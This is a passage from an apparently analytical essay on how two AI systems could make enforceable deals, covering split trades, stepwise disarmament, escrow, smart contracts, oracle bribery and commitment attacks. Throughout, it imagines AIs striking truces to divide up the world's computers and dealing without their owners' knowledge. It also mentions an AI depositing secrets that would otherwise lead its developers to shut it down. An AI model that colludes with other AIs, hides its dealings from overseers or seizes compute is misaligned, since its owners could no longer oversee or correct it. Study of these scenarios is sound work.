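Martin and Schlag (2020), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, solve this by assuming that at least one party ignores very small gains. If B wouldn't bother to cheat for 0.1 hours or less, it will hand over a last piece of 0.1 hours. That piece is worth 0.2 to A, so A is willing to give 0.2 hours just before it, which makes B willing to give 0.4 before that, and so on. The whole trade then takes nine handovers, compared with 200 if every piece were 0.1 hours. B gives 1.5 hours, then A gives 5.8, B 6.4, A 3.2, B 1.6, A 0.8, B 0.4, A 0.2 and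 B 0.1.

Their reasons for ignoring small gains include embarrassment, reluctance to break a promise and the effort of deciding whether to cheat. These seem to fit people better than an AI that can work out the value of cheating with almost no effort.

Martin and Schlag also suggest ending an exchange with something of little value to the giver but valuable to the receiver, such as the key to a car. An AI could send encrypted data first and the decryption key last. It would gain nothing by withholding the key, but it could still threaten to do so and demand more.

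A small deposit works even against an AI that counts every fraction of a point. If A and B trade one hour at a time and B has locked up 1.1, B loses more than it saves by keeping its last hour, provided the check is reliable. A then has good reason to give its own last hour, and the whole trade can go ahead. Splitting the trade partly solves the problem of deposits that are too small, because a deposit of 1.1 now protects a trade in which B could otherwise have taken ten hours without giving its own.

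### Disarming by steps

A and B could give up their means of attack piece by piece, even though a party wouldn't seize most of the world's computers in ten equal steps. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) analysed games in which two players take turns permanently giving up options before they play.

In the plain prisoner's dilemma, players can't be expected to give up in one step the option to defect, because if A does it first, B has no reason to follow. Deng and Conitzer therefore let each player lower its maximum probability of defecting. This probability could also stand for the share of its resources that a player keeps for attacking. If A keeps a share p, B keeps a share q, and both use all they kept, A gets 2 + p − 2q under the payoffs used here. When A gives up a tenth of its capacity, its own payoff falls by 0.1 and B's rises by 0.2, the same ratio as in the trade of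 machine hours.

The last step fails here too, so Deng and Conitzer make it unpredictable. After each cut, a random draw ends the process with a fixed probability. Suppose the probability is 10% and each cut removes 40% of what a party has left. A goes first, from 100% to 60%. If B does the same, it gives up 0.4 points. There is then a 90% chance that the process continues and A goes from 60% to 36%. That cut would be worth 0.48 to B, so B can expect 0.43 on average. B therefore gains slightly by making its own cut, even without counting later rounds. If each cut removed half, B would give up 0.5 for an average return of 0.45, and the process would never start.

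On average the draw ends the process after ten cuts, and by then each party has about 8% of its capacity left. But one time in ten the process ends after the first cut. A then has 60% of its capacity while B still has 100%, and A gets 0.6 points, less than the 1 point it would have got without disarming.

The order in which the sides give things up also matters. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) gives an example in which each side has two weapons. Either weapon takes 2 points from the other side, but only the first also gains its user 1 point. Without disarmament, both sides use the first weapon and get −1 each. Instead, one side can give up its first weapon and keep the second until the other side has given up both of its own. It then scraps the second, and both sides end up at 0. If the other side refuses to disarm, the first can retaliate with the weapon it kept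 and hold the other to −1 at best. In general, though, finding out whether a safe order exists is computationally hard when weapons can't be given up in fractions.

Both papers assume that a party can't recover what it has given up. But A could delete its attack software in front of B and restore it from a backup an hour later. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) treats disarmament as a promise that others can verify afterwards, by checking whether the party did something it had promised not to do. A deposit would give A some reason to keep such a promise, as long as the victim's loss doesn't make it impossible to punish A.

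### What an AI could lock up

The Belgae, a group of tribes that joined forces against Julius Caesar, gave each other hostages. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari mention this as an early dual deposit. Hostages met the main requirements for a deposit, since the tribe that gave them cared about losing them, couldn't easily get them back by force, and could presumably do without them for a while. AIs would have more trouble finding a deposit that meets these requirements.

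Money is easy to count and divide, and A doesn't need to have it at hand. But A has to care about losing it. An AI that wants money only to buy computers won't mind losing its deposit if breaking the deal gets it the computers directly.

Most AIs would value computing capacity, whatever their goals. But A also needs it in the meantime, and A still controls the machines in its own data centre, regardless of what the contract says. Prepaid claims on another company's machines would be better, provided that A can't hack that company.

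A could deposit a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A would lose nothing if the holder destroyed the copy, because it has others, so the holder would instead threaten to give it to B, which could study it for weaknesses. A could also deposit secrets that the holder would threaten to reveal, such as details of flaws in A's own defences or evidence that would lead its developers to shut it down. Keeping these secret might matter more to A than any sum of money, which could help deter cheating when the gain from it is large.

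But nobody can force the holder to return a secret without keeping a copy, a problem Pagnia and colleagues note for digital services generally. A would have to trust the holder for as long as the secret mattered, and a dishonest holder could blackmail A long after the deal was over. A could also make the secret useless as escrow by patching the flaws, and then cheat.

A has to wait to get its deposit back. Let δ again be what a later payoff is worth to A as a fraction of the same payoff today. Even with a perfect check, the deposit d deters A only if δd is more than 1. A also loses (1 − δ)d by waiting, and this has to be less than 1, the gain from the deal. Both conditions can hold only if δ is above 1/2, almost the same limit as for repeated dealing. Escrow can still do better when it settles quickly, because an AI with a month left may care a great deal about what it gets back tomorrow.

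### The holder as the weak point

The discussion so far assumes that the holder does its job faithfully, but the holder could steal both deposits, or A could bribe it to overlook a breach. If A stands to gain 1,000 by cheating, A can offer the holder far more than the fee for honest service. In the formula, a holder that A can bribe, hack or threaten lowers q, and a deposit of any size is useless when q is zero.

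An escrow agent that serves many parties also holds a lot that could be stolen. Hackers took $6.3 billion in digital currency from the exchange Binance within minutes in October 2026, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). The theft is evidence that large pools of assets attract capable attackers, although Binance is not an escrow agent.

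A and B could spread the risk over several holders, an arrangement that *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) examines for fair exchange. If any two of three holders can release a deposit, a thief has to corrupt two of them, and the other two can still release it if one disappears. Requiring all three would make theft harder, but then a single holder could block every refund and demand payment for its consent. Extra holders add little protection if they all run the same software, because A may be able to break into all of them through the same flaw. The parties could instead leave the deposits to a program on a blockchain, which can't be bribed but will follow its rules even if they contain a mistake.

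## Smart contracts: letting a program hold the assets

Before A and B put their deposits in a smart contract, they need to know that it will run as written, that nobody can change it, and that the code does what they meant.

### How a blockchain runs a program

Thousands of computers each keep a copy of the ledger, which lists accounts and what each holds. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, some accounts belong to users and some to programs. A user spends from an account by signing a message, called a transaction, with the account's secret key. A program's account has no secret key, so coins leave it only when the code sends them.

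Running a program takes four steps:

1. A signs a transaction that names the program and supplies its inputs, such as a deposit of 1.5 coins, and sends it to the network.
2. One computer, chosen for that turn, collects waiting transactions into a block and decides their order.
3. The other computers check the signatures and run the same programs on the same inputs in the same order. They reject the block if they get different results.
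4. The next block includes the hash of this one. Changing an old entry would change its block's hash, so the later blocks would no longer match.

Ethereum, the chain that would hold A's and B's deposits, also relies on deposits itself. Computers called validators propose its blocks and vote on them. Each validator has locked up coins and loses some if others can prove that it broke certain rules.

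Step 3 works only if a program gives the same result on every machine. A smart contract can't open a web page or read a sensor, because two machines might get different data and compute different results for the next block. Any outside data it needs has to arrive in a transaction. Users also pay a fee for each step of computation, which gives them a reason to keep contracts short.

### A contract for the truce

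A and B could write their one-month truce as the following program. They have chosen two outside reporters, R1 and R2, to judge whether anyone attacked.

```
when A or B sends 1.5 coins before day 1:
    record the deposit

when R1 or R2 sends a signed verdict from day 31 to day 35:
    check the signature
    record that reporter's first verdict only
    (allowed verdicts: "nobody", "A", "B", "both")

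when anyone asks for settlement after day 35 (once only):
    if either deposit is missing:
        return whatever was deposited
    else if both verdicts arrived and they match:
        destroy the deposit of each party named
        return the rest
    else:
        return both deposits
```

In an honest run, A and B each send 1.5 coins and neither attacks. R1 and R2 both sign "nobody" on day 31. After day 35, B asks for settlement, and the contract returns 1.5 coins to each party. If a coin is worth one point, each party ends up with the 2 points that the truce gives.

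Suppose A attacks on day 12. Both reporters sign "A", and the contract destroys A's deposit and returns B's. A ends up with 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points, less than it would have got by keeping the truce. A can't block the penalty, because it has no key to the contract's account.

A could do better by paying R1 to sign "nobody". R2 still signs "A", the verdicts don't match, and the last line returns both deposits, so A keeps all 3 points. If A and B changed that line to destroy both deposits, one corrupt reporter could make two honest parties lose their deposits, or demand money not to. The contract would carry out either rule as written, but its code can't detect that R1 lied. Such reporters are known as oracles, and finding trustworthy ones is a separate problem.

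### Swapping with a hash and a deadline

A and B don't need reporters if everything they want to exchange is already on a blockchain. *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) analyses a way to swap assets on different blockchains without a trusted holder. Suppose A has coins worth 10 on one chain and B has coins worth 10 on another.

1. A picks a secret number and computes its hash.
2. A locks its coins in a contract on the first chain. The contract pays B if B supplies the secret within 48 hours, and otherwise refunds A.
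3. B copies the hash into a contract on the second chain and locks its own coins there. This contract pays A if A supplies the secret within 24 hours, and otherwise refunds B.
4. A claims B's coins by sending the secret to the second contract, which makes the secret public.
5. B reads the secret and uses it to claim A's coins.

If B never locks its coins, A gets a refund after 48 hours. If A never reveals the secret, both get refunds. The deadlines have to differ because otherwise A could reveal the secret at the last moment, leaving B no time to use it. Herlihy showed that longer rings of trades can work similarly, provided everyone can reach everyone else by following the transfers from giver to receiver.

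The blockchains act as the third party here, so the swap is consistent with the proof that two strangers can't swap fairly without one. The swap gives one side an advantage, much as contract signing does. Once B has locked its coins, A has up to a day to watch the market. A can let the deadline pass and keep its own 10 if B's coins fall to 8, or go ahead if they rise to 12. B has no such choice. B could also lose everything if it went offline, or if someone kept its claim out of the blocks until A's refund came due.

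### What the blockchain guarantees

The chain guarantees that the code runs as written, as long as enough validators follow the rules and the hashes and signatures stay secure. This guarantee covers only assets recorded on the chain. A and B could create a token representing A's data centre, and a contract could transfer it to B, but A would still have the building. B would own only a ledger entry unless the machines had remote locks that responded to the contract.

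Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point to the same limit in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, but still expect software to be more useful in the short term than legal contracts or public promises. Those depend on physical force or social norms, and it isn't clear how reliably today's agents respond to either. AIs can use ordinary smart contracts. One agent can publish a contract that pays another under stated conditions, and the other can read the code before relying on it. Nobody has to approve the contract or learn who its users are, which would matter to two AIs dealing without their owners' knowledge, though the code and payments would normally be public.

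A contract can also make one party's contribution depend on another's. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) treats joint investment as especially suitable for this, because deposits and automatic transfers make such promises concrete. For example, A could lock up 10 coins in a contract that invests only as many of them as B invests, so B can't leave A to pay for everything.

Chan and colleagues also consider who could be harmed. An agent that misunderstands its user might commit the user's money to a project the user doesn't want. Agents that cooperate better with each other may do so at the expense of outsiders, including people who are less able to use the technology. A truce between A and B could harm anyone they then attack together. Chan and colleagues also propose ways to undo agents' actions, such as reversing a payment if an independent monitor finds that one agent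 manipulated the other. That would limit the damage from mistakes, but whoever can reverse a payment can also release a party from its commitment.

### When the terms or the signal are corrupt

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that researchers who study cooperation between AIs too often assume a trustworthy mediator. Their position paper has no experiments and draws its evidence from blockchains, where programs already compete for large sums.

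One of their examples is a game between two cars at a crossroads that take instructions from a shared signal. If the signal tells one car to stop and the other to proceed with caution, the second gets 6 points by obeying and 7 by speeding through. A contract that destroys more than 1 point of a car's deposit whenever it disobeys would remove the incentive to speed. But a car that always obeys averages only 4.3 points, because it sometimes has to stop. It could get 7 every time by bribing whoever runs the signal. Both cars would then obey perfectly, and the deposits would be enforcing a rigged signal.

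Sun and colleagues describe two ways to make sure agents run what they committed to. One is a cryptographic proof that a computation followed the agreed program. In 2023, such proofs made running a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, about 10 to 20 times slower on an ordinary processor. The other is to watch for cheating and punish it. This adds less overhead, but it fails when a single breach is worth far more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite blockchain incidents that caused losses of $20 million.

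### Flaws in the code

In 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, a fund that ran as a smart contract. That June, an attacker used a flaw in its withdrawal code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. Every computer on the network had run the code correctly, but the code allowed the theft.

In July, most of Ethereum's users reversed the outcome by adopting new software that moved the money to a contract from which the investors could recover it. A minority refused and continued the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic. So a blockchain's rules hold only until the people who run it agree to change them. A and B can't count on a rescue, though. In 2017, a user accidentally destroyed code that many wallets from the company Parity depended on, freezing about 514,000 ether, and proposals to restore the code failed.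 The community might also overturn a contract that was working as A and B intended, for example if people learned that A and B were using it to divide up stolen computers.

AI systems have become good at finding such flaws. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that ten AI models had between them produced working attacks on 207 of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. In simulations on 2,849 newer contracts with no known flaws, models found two new flaws, and exploiting them would have yielded $3,694. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published a test called EVMbench in February 2026. On its attack tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now.

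This ability helps A and B check a contract before they put money into it. But if A is better at it than B, A may spot a flaw that B misses, sign without mentioning it, and empty the contract later. A short contract gives the weaker party a better chance of finding such flaws. The truce contract above has only a few rules, so B could check every combination of verdicts and missing deposits. B could also demand a machine-checked proof that the code matches a written specification, but B would still have to check that the specification covers everything it cares about.

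### Keys that can change the contract

Many contracts let an administrator with a secret key pause them or replace their code. The administrator can then fix flaws, but anyone who steals the key can rewrite the deal. Someone outside the deal may also control the asset itself. Circle, which issues the dollar-linked token USDC, can freeze tokens at a particular address. If A and B used USDC for their deposits, Circle could block the refunds, even if nobody could change the contract.

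A and B could require both their signatures for any change, so that neither could change the terms alone, though A could then block the repair of a flaw that favoured it. If an outside administrator held the key instead, a mandatory delay before each change would give A and B notice, but this helps only if the contract also lets them withdraw in time. If nobody held a key, A and B could not correct any mistakes in the contract.

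### Who controls the chain

The validator that proposes a block decides which transactions go in and in what order. Suppose A sends a transaction offering up to 12 coins for a token that now costs 10. The proposer can see this, buy the token first at 10, and sell it to A at 12. Sun and colleagues point out that a proposer can simulate the effects of other agents' transactions before choosing its own, while those agents must act without knowing the proposer's move.

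*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) describes how agents can use hashes to hide their moves. Each agent first publishes a hash of its intended action combined with a random number, then reveals the action after a delay. This roughly doubles the cost, because each action takes two transactions. An agent can also spoil the process by never revealing its action, so the contract may need to take a deposit from each agent and keep it if the agent fails to do so.

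A proposer can also leave a transaction out. One delay does little harm if later proposers include the transaction, but just before a deadline it can change the outcome. If R2's verdict in the truce contract arrived on the last evening and A could keep it out of the blocks until day 36, A would get its deposit back despite having attacked.

*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) shows how a single validator might get others to discard a block that is already on the chain. Every 12 seconds, a different validator becomes the proposer of a new block, and a committee votes for the latest block. The voters get about a quarter of their reward only if the next proposer includes their votes in time. The next proposer can therefore announce that it will include only votes for the block before the latest one. Voters who ignore this lose that part of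 their reward, so those that care only about money comply. The proposer then replaces the latest block and takes the profitable transactions in it.

Sarenche and colleagues estimate that this would have earned the proposer an extra €170 per block at October 2024 prices, 56% more than usual. The attack works only if voters know about the threat and act on it, and large groups of validators could resist some versions by coordinating. Sarenche and colleagues propose a defence in which many members of the next committee, instead of one proposer, decide which votes arrived on time. They estimate this would make blocks about 14% larger. Meanwhile, A and B can protect themselves against short reversals by waiting for Ethereum to finalise a block, which normally takes about 13 minutes, and by setting deadlines days ahead.

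Attackers could also use a smart contract to recruit help. *Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) proves that it can be an equilibrium for validators to join a coalition that takes over the chain. If the coalition can lose any one member and still succeed, a validator that stays out can't stop the attack and gets nothing.

*[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* summarises an attack described by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, in which the briber may pay nothing. In a simple case, each participant earns 25 coins if it supports the version of the ledger that wins, and nothing otherwise. The attacker commits to pay 25.01 coins to everyone who supports the false version, but only if that version loses. A participant that expects the false version to win gets 25 by supporting it and 0 by opposing it. One that expects it to lose gets 25.01 by supporting it and 25 by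 opposing it. Everyone therefore does better by supporting the false version, so it wins and the attacker pays nobody. In a comment on the post, Buterin suggested that participants could split their votes 51 to 49 in favour of the true version. The attack would then narrowly fail and the attacker would owe bribes to almost half of them, but they would have to trust each other to split their votes that way.

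### Could faster algorithms break the hashes and signatures?

The hashes and signatures would fail if someone found a fast enough way to solve the mathematical problems behind them. Reversing a hash, for example, can be written as a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT, so a faster method for 3-SAT might seem to threaten blockchains.

Such a method wouldn't necessarily give a practical attack. Theoretical results of this kind concern how solving time grows as puzzles get very large. Reversing SHA-256, the hash function Bitcoin uses, means solving a puzzle with something like 100,000 variables. Even if solving a puzzle with n variables took only 2^√n steps, this one would take about 2^316, more than the roughly 2^256 guesses needed to find a match by trying random inputs. A speed-up of that size wouldn't by itself make forging signatures practical either.

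Still, anyone who learned to forge signatures could empty ordinary accounts and sign false verdicts in R1's and R2's names. The truce contract would accept those verdicts, even though its own account has no key to steal. The network's operators could switch to a new kind of signature, but only if they learned of the problem in time.

### Committing first at others' expense

A party that can bind itself can also use that power against the other party. Suppose B has a coin that A wants, and A can destroy a fund worth 100 to each of them. A's threat to destroy the fund unless B hands over the coin isn't credible, because carrying it out would lose A 100 and gain it nothing. B keeps its coin, which is worth 1, and A gains nothing.

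But A can transfer its control of the fund to a smart contract that destroys the fund at noon unless B has paid. B can read the code and see that A no longer has a choice. B now loses 1 by paying and 100 by refusing, so it pays. A gets the coin and nothing is destroyed. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) give essentially this example in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, with nuclear annihilation in place of the lost fund. They call such moves Stackelberg attacks, after an economist who studied markets in which one firm commits before the others.

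B could have protected itself by first locking the coin in a contract that never pays A, which would have made A's threat pointless. But if A moves first, it can write its contract to destroy the fund if B locks the coin away like this. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as a party's choice to give up some of its own later moves, possibly depending on what others commit to. In this model, going first is never a disadvantage, because a party can always deploy an empty contract that binds it to nothing. If both parties rushed to make incompatible threats, they could lose the fund even though neither wanted to. The proposer of a block decides which contract comes first, so it could sell that position.

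Even the escrow for selling a digital file is vulnerable. In the earlier example, the price was 10, the file was worth 15 to the buyer, and each side deposited 2. An honest trade leaves the buyer 5 better off. Landis and Schwartzbach show that the seller can commit first, promising to send the right file only if the buyer has bound itself to complain about it falsely. If the buyer agrees, it gets the file but loses its deposit, for a gain of 15 − 10 − 2 = 3. If it refuses, the seller sends a wrong file and the buyer gets its money back, for a gain of 0, so the buyer agrees.

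The seller earns nothing extra from this attack, and the proof assumes the seller will harm the buyer when doing so is free. A greedier seller could use the same threat to demand a side payment of almost 5. A deposit above 5 would stop the forced complaint, because the buyer would rather refuse than lose that much. But Landis and Schwartzbach add that if the seller can also threaten to send garbage, the attack works with a deposit of any size.

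Auctions have a similar weakness. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) analyses an auction with three bidders and two identical items. Suppose the bidders value an item at 25, 50 and 75 coins, they all know each other's valuations, and winners pay what they bid. Normally the two bidders with the highest valuations each bid just over 25, and the auctioneer collects about 50.

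Now the lowest bidder deploys a contract first. The contract commits it to bid two pennies if the other two bind themselves to bid one penny each, and just over 50 if they don't. If they refuse, the middle bidder gets nothing and the top bidder has to pay about 50, leaving it with 25. If they agree, the lowest bidder gets one item and the other two draw lots for the second, which is worth 25 on average to the middle bidder and 37.5 to the top bidder. Both do better by agreeing, so they do. The lowest bidder gains 25 instead of 0, the top bidder's gain drops from 50 to 37.5, and the auctioneer gets three pennies.

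These attacks are harder when bidders' valuations differ widely, and the model assumes that bidders know each other's valuations. But blockchains use similar auctions to sell space in their blocks, and Landis and Schwartzbach suggest lotteries might be better. They also say such attacks may help predict how advanced AI systems with internet access would behave.

### Defences

A and B can test a deal for this weakness before they sign it. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if its outcomes stay the same when the players can deploy contracts before play, in any order. A computer can check this efficiently for two parties who can see each other's moves, but the check is computationally hard in general for more than two. A deal that is safe when everyone can make commitments is also safe when only some can, so A and B should test the case in which everyone can. Letting the victim deploy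 a contract last doesn't remove an attack, because by then the others have already responded to the threat.

Landis and Schwartzbach found that a different escrow, designed by Schwartzbach, passes the test. The buyer pays the price into a contract, and the seller sends the goods directly to the buyer. If the buyer complains, it adds a deposit. The seller can then either give up, or match the deposit and have an oracle decide who was honest. The winner receives the price and gets its own deposit back.

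Suppose the price and the deposits are all 10, and the oracle is wrong 10% of the time. An honest sale brings the seller 10. If the seller forces the buyer to complain falsely, it has a 90% chance of getting the 10 and a 10% chance of losing its deposit. That averages 8, less than it would make from an honest sale. The seller's threat not to deliver is also weaker, because a buyer that receives nothing can complain and will probably get its money back. The design fails if the oracle is wrong at least half the time or if the seller can bribe it.

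## How the arrangement learns what happened

The truce contract relies on R1 and R2 because the ledger records A's deposit but not whether A attacked B, switched off a data centre or did a piece of work well. Getting such facts into a contract reliably is difficult, and programmers call this the oracle problem.

Chan and colleagues see the difficulty of learning what happened as the main limit on smart contracts between agents. An agreement about a building, for example, may depend on what the building looks like, and a smart contract is no use without a reliable digital link to such facts. Sun and colleagues add that agents may deliberately misreport what they know to the mediator that designs or runs their deal.

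### Some facts are easier to settle than others

| Claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| An event on the ledger | A paid B 10 coins by Friday | The contract looks it up |
| A mathematical result | B proved the theorem A wanted | A proof-checking program goes through every step |
| A sensor reading | A's data centre drew no power last night | Somebody reads a meter and signs the figure |
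| The quality of work | B's protein design is worth the price | An expert judges it, perhaps after months of tests |
| An intention | A attacked B on purpose | A judge infers it from what A did |

Even the first two rows can cause trouble. A proof checker requires no judgment calls, but A still has to make sure the formal statement is the theorem it wanted. A ledger shows which account sent coins, but not who owns the account. Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events with cryptocurrency, has a contract on activity in wallets that the firm Arkham attributes to Bitcoin's unknown inventor. Users had challenged two proposed "yes" rulings by early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

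With sensors, A may bypass a perfectly working meter by running a second cable around it. For the last two rows, there is nothing to read off, so A and B need someone's judgement.

### One reporter or several

The simplest method is to name one reporter and have the contract act on its signed report. The Associated Press has experimented with publishing US election results on Ethereum in this way, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets on blockchains. But if a reporter expects to earn 20 coins from future work and would lose all that income by lying, A can buy a false report for a little over 20 coins.

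When the fact to be reported is a number, A and B can use several reporters and take the median, the middle value when the reports are in order. Suppose A's data centre is secretly drawing about 40 megawatts. Three honest reporters measure 38, 40 and 41, and A has bribed the other two to report 0. The average is 23.8, but the median is 38, which is close to the true figure. A would have to bribe a third reporter to bring the median down to 0.

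This doesn't help if all the reporters rely on the same source, because an error in that source will mislead even honest reporters. Polymarket used a public map of the front lines in Ukraine to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the city of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* describes how someone edited the map, just as the bet was being settled, to show a Russian advance that hadn't happened.

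### Voting with something at stake

Polymarket sends its disputes to UMA, a system in which people who hold a digital token vote on what happened. It is meant for questions such as whether a politician used a certain word in a debate, which no program can compute but on which most people who looked into it would agree. As UMA describes it, the process has five steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond.
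2. For a set period, anyone can dispute the answer by putting down a bond of their own.
3. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets its bond back, plus a reward.
4. If somebody does, token holders who have locked up their tokens vote. They have 24 hours to vote in secret and another 24 to reveal their votes.
5. An answer wins if it gets 65% of the locked-up tokens. Holders who voted for another answer, or didn't vote, lose some of their tokens to those who voted for the winner.

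On Polymarket, a first dispute leads to a new proposal, and only a second one leads to a vote.

Most proposed answers are never disputed. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) counted 27,378 proposals and 64 disputes in one group of Polymarket contracts in November 2025. A single address made 45% of the proposals. The first proposal matched the final result 99.9% of the time, but this only shows that proposals were rarely overturned, not that they were true. A and B would at least watch each other's proposals closely.

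### When a false verdict is worth buying

Suppose voters have locked up 1,000 tokens worth 1 coin each, and A would gain V coins from a false verdict on its deal with B.

A could buy 650 tokens from the present voters for 650 coins and outvote the rest. The attack costs less than 650 coins because A still owns the tokens afterwards. UMA makes holders wait a week before they can withdraw, which gives the price time to fall if people notice the fraud. The attack pays whenever V is more than A's loss, which is 325 coins if the price halves and 65 if it falls by 10%.

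A may be able to recover its deposit without winning the vote, because the truce contract returns both deposits if it has no agreed verdict by the deadline. If A and B kept that rule but used UMA's voters instead of R1 and R2, A could hold just over 35% of the tokens and keep any answer from reaching the 65% needed for a verdict.

The same voters also rule on other people's contracts. If 100 contracts would each pay a cheat 10 coins, the cheat could use the same 650 tokens to win 1,000 coins. UMA's older documentation therefore compares the cost of taking control with the total profit from corrupting every contract at once. It assumes a simple-majority rule, so the voting tokens have to be worth more than twice that total to make this attack unprofitable.

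Bribing voters can be far cheaper than buying tokens. Suppose 1,000 voters each hold one token worth one coin, and a false verdict would halve the token's price. A voter certain to decide the result would want at least 0.5 coins for its vote, and 650 such bribes would cost 325 coins. But one vote in a thousand rarely decides the result. If the chance that it does is 1%, the voter expects to lose only 0.005 coins, and 650 bribes cost little more than 3 coins, plus something to cover the penalty for ending up on the losing side. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, found the same effect among the computers that run some blockchains. Concentrating the tokens among a few holders would give each more reason to protect the price, but would also make it easier for them to agree to cheat.

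Secret voting doesn't prevent this, because UMA's voters reveal their votes on the second day and the briber can pay them then.

The bribe may even cost nothing. In the earlier example with two versions of a ledger, the attacker promised to pay only if the false version lost. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) first explains this kind of bribe for votes like these. If voters earn 1 coin for siding with the majority, an attacker can sway them by promising 1.1 coins for a false vote, to be paid only if the false side loses.

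Deposits make the promise harder to make. If voters in the minority also lose a deposit of 20 coins, A has to promise more than 21. If the plan narrowly fails with 1,000 voters, A would owe about 10,500 coins instead of about 550, and it has to convince the voters that it could pay. Buterin thought such a system might be safe enough if nobody was that rich. Two AIs dividing up most of the world's computers might well be that rich, and the price of a token would hardly matter to the winner.

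### The Ukraine minerals bet

In March 2025, a Polymarket contract with about $7 million in bets depended on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal before April. Neither government had announced an agreement, but the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and the contract paid those who had bet on "yes". Proposing an answer required a bond of only $750.

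CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reported suspicions that a large UMA holder had manipulated the vote. The holder's roughly 1.3 million tokens made it one of the five largest voters. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but said this wasn't a market failure and refused refunds. UMA's supporters replied that the system had worked as intended. Nobody involved seems to have made a large profit.

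One holder of that size probably couldn't have reached 65% alone. *SoK* puts the combined share of the five largest wallets at 45.6%. But voters lose tokens when they end up in the minority, so if they expect a big holder to win, they have a reason to vote with it even when they think it is wrong. Barron's (2026) describes a later case in which the betting price seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the votes had announced its choice in a chat room.

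Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that holders want to rule honestly because a manipulated system would make their tokens worthless. This argument is weaker for holders who have also bet on the result. In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found a voter with a stake in the result in about one in five disputes, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). Barron's found such voters in 36 of 50 disputes it picked at random, and in every case they voted the way they had bet. That doesn't prove they voted dishonestly, since people bet on what they believe. But a holder who would lose 1 coin from a small fall in the token's price and gain 5 from its bet has a reason to vote dishonestly even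 without a bribe.

### Agents that hire each other

AI agents that buy services from each other have the same problem on a smaller scale. ERC-8183, a standard proposed for Ethereum in 2026, describes an escrow with three roles:

1. A client agent creates a job, names an evaluator and a deadline, and pays the price into a smart contract.
2. A provider agent does the work and submits it.
3. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the provider. If the evaluator rejects it, the client gets a refund.
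4. If the deadline passes without a ruling, the client can take its money back.

Virtuals, a platform for AI agents, uses the same roles in its Agent Commerce Protocol. The evaluator can be a person, an AI model or, if software can check the work, another program. A related standard, ERC-8004, provides shared registers of agents' identities, client feedback, and checks by outsiders.

A party that controls the evaluator can cheat the other. Suppose the price is 10, the work costs the provider 6, and it is worth 15 to the client. ERC-8183 allows the client to be its own evaluator, so a dishonest client could read good work, reject it, and come out 15 ahead instead of 5, while the provider loses 6. If the provider controlled the evaluator, it could submit worthless work and collect 10. A provider can check who the evaluator is before it starts work, but an unfamiliar evaluator may be the client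 under another name.

An independent evaluator still makes mistakes. If it rejects good work 10% of the time and approves rubbish 20% of the time, the provider makes an average of 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3 from good work and 0.2 × 10 = 2 from rubbish. Honest work is only slightly better, and it becomes the worse choice once the evaluator approves rubbish more than 30% of the time. If the provider also put down a deposit of 5 and lost it whenever the evaluator rejected its work, good work would bring in an average of 2.5 and rubbish would lose 2.

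The basic design doesn't allow appeals, so a wrong ruling is final unless the parties add a stage such as a vote or a second evaluator. Under the deadline rule, a provider also loses its pay if the evaluator goes offline.

### How reliable are AI judges?

An AI model can rule on a dispute in seconds for less than a cent, while a UMA vote takes days. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and let them search the web for information from before the vote. The best model agreed with UMA's voters 89.6% of the time, and GPT-4o 78.4%. These figures measure only agreement, so a model that made the same mistake as the voters would get credit for it.

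Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several judges are better than one. Three small or older models got the same search results on 1,189 settled questions from Kalshi, a betting exchange that decides outcomes itself. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4%. If three judges were each right 82% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 91% of the time. Voting helped much less here because the models tended to get the same questions wrong.

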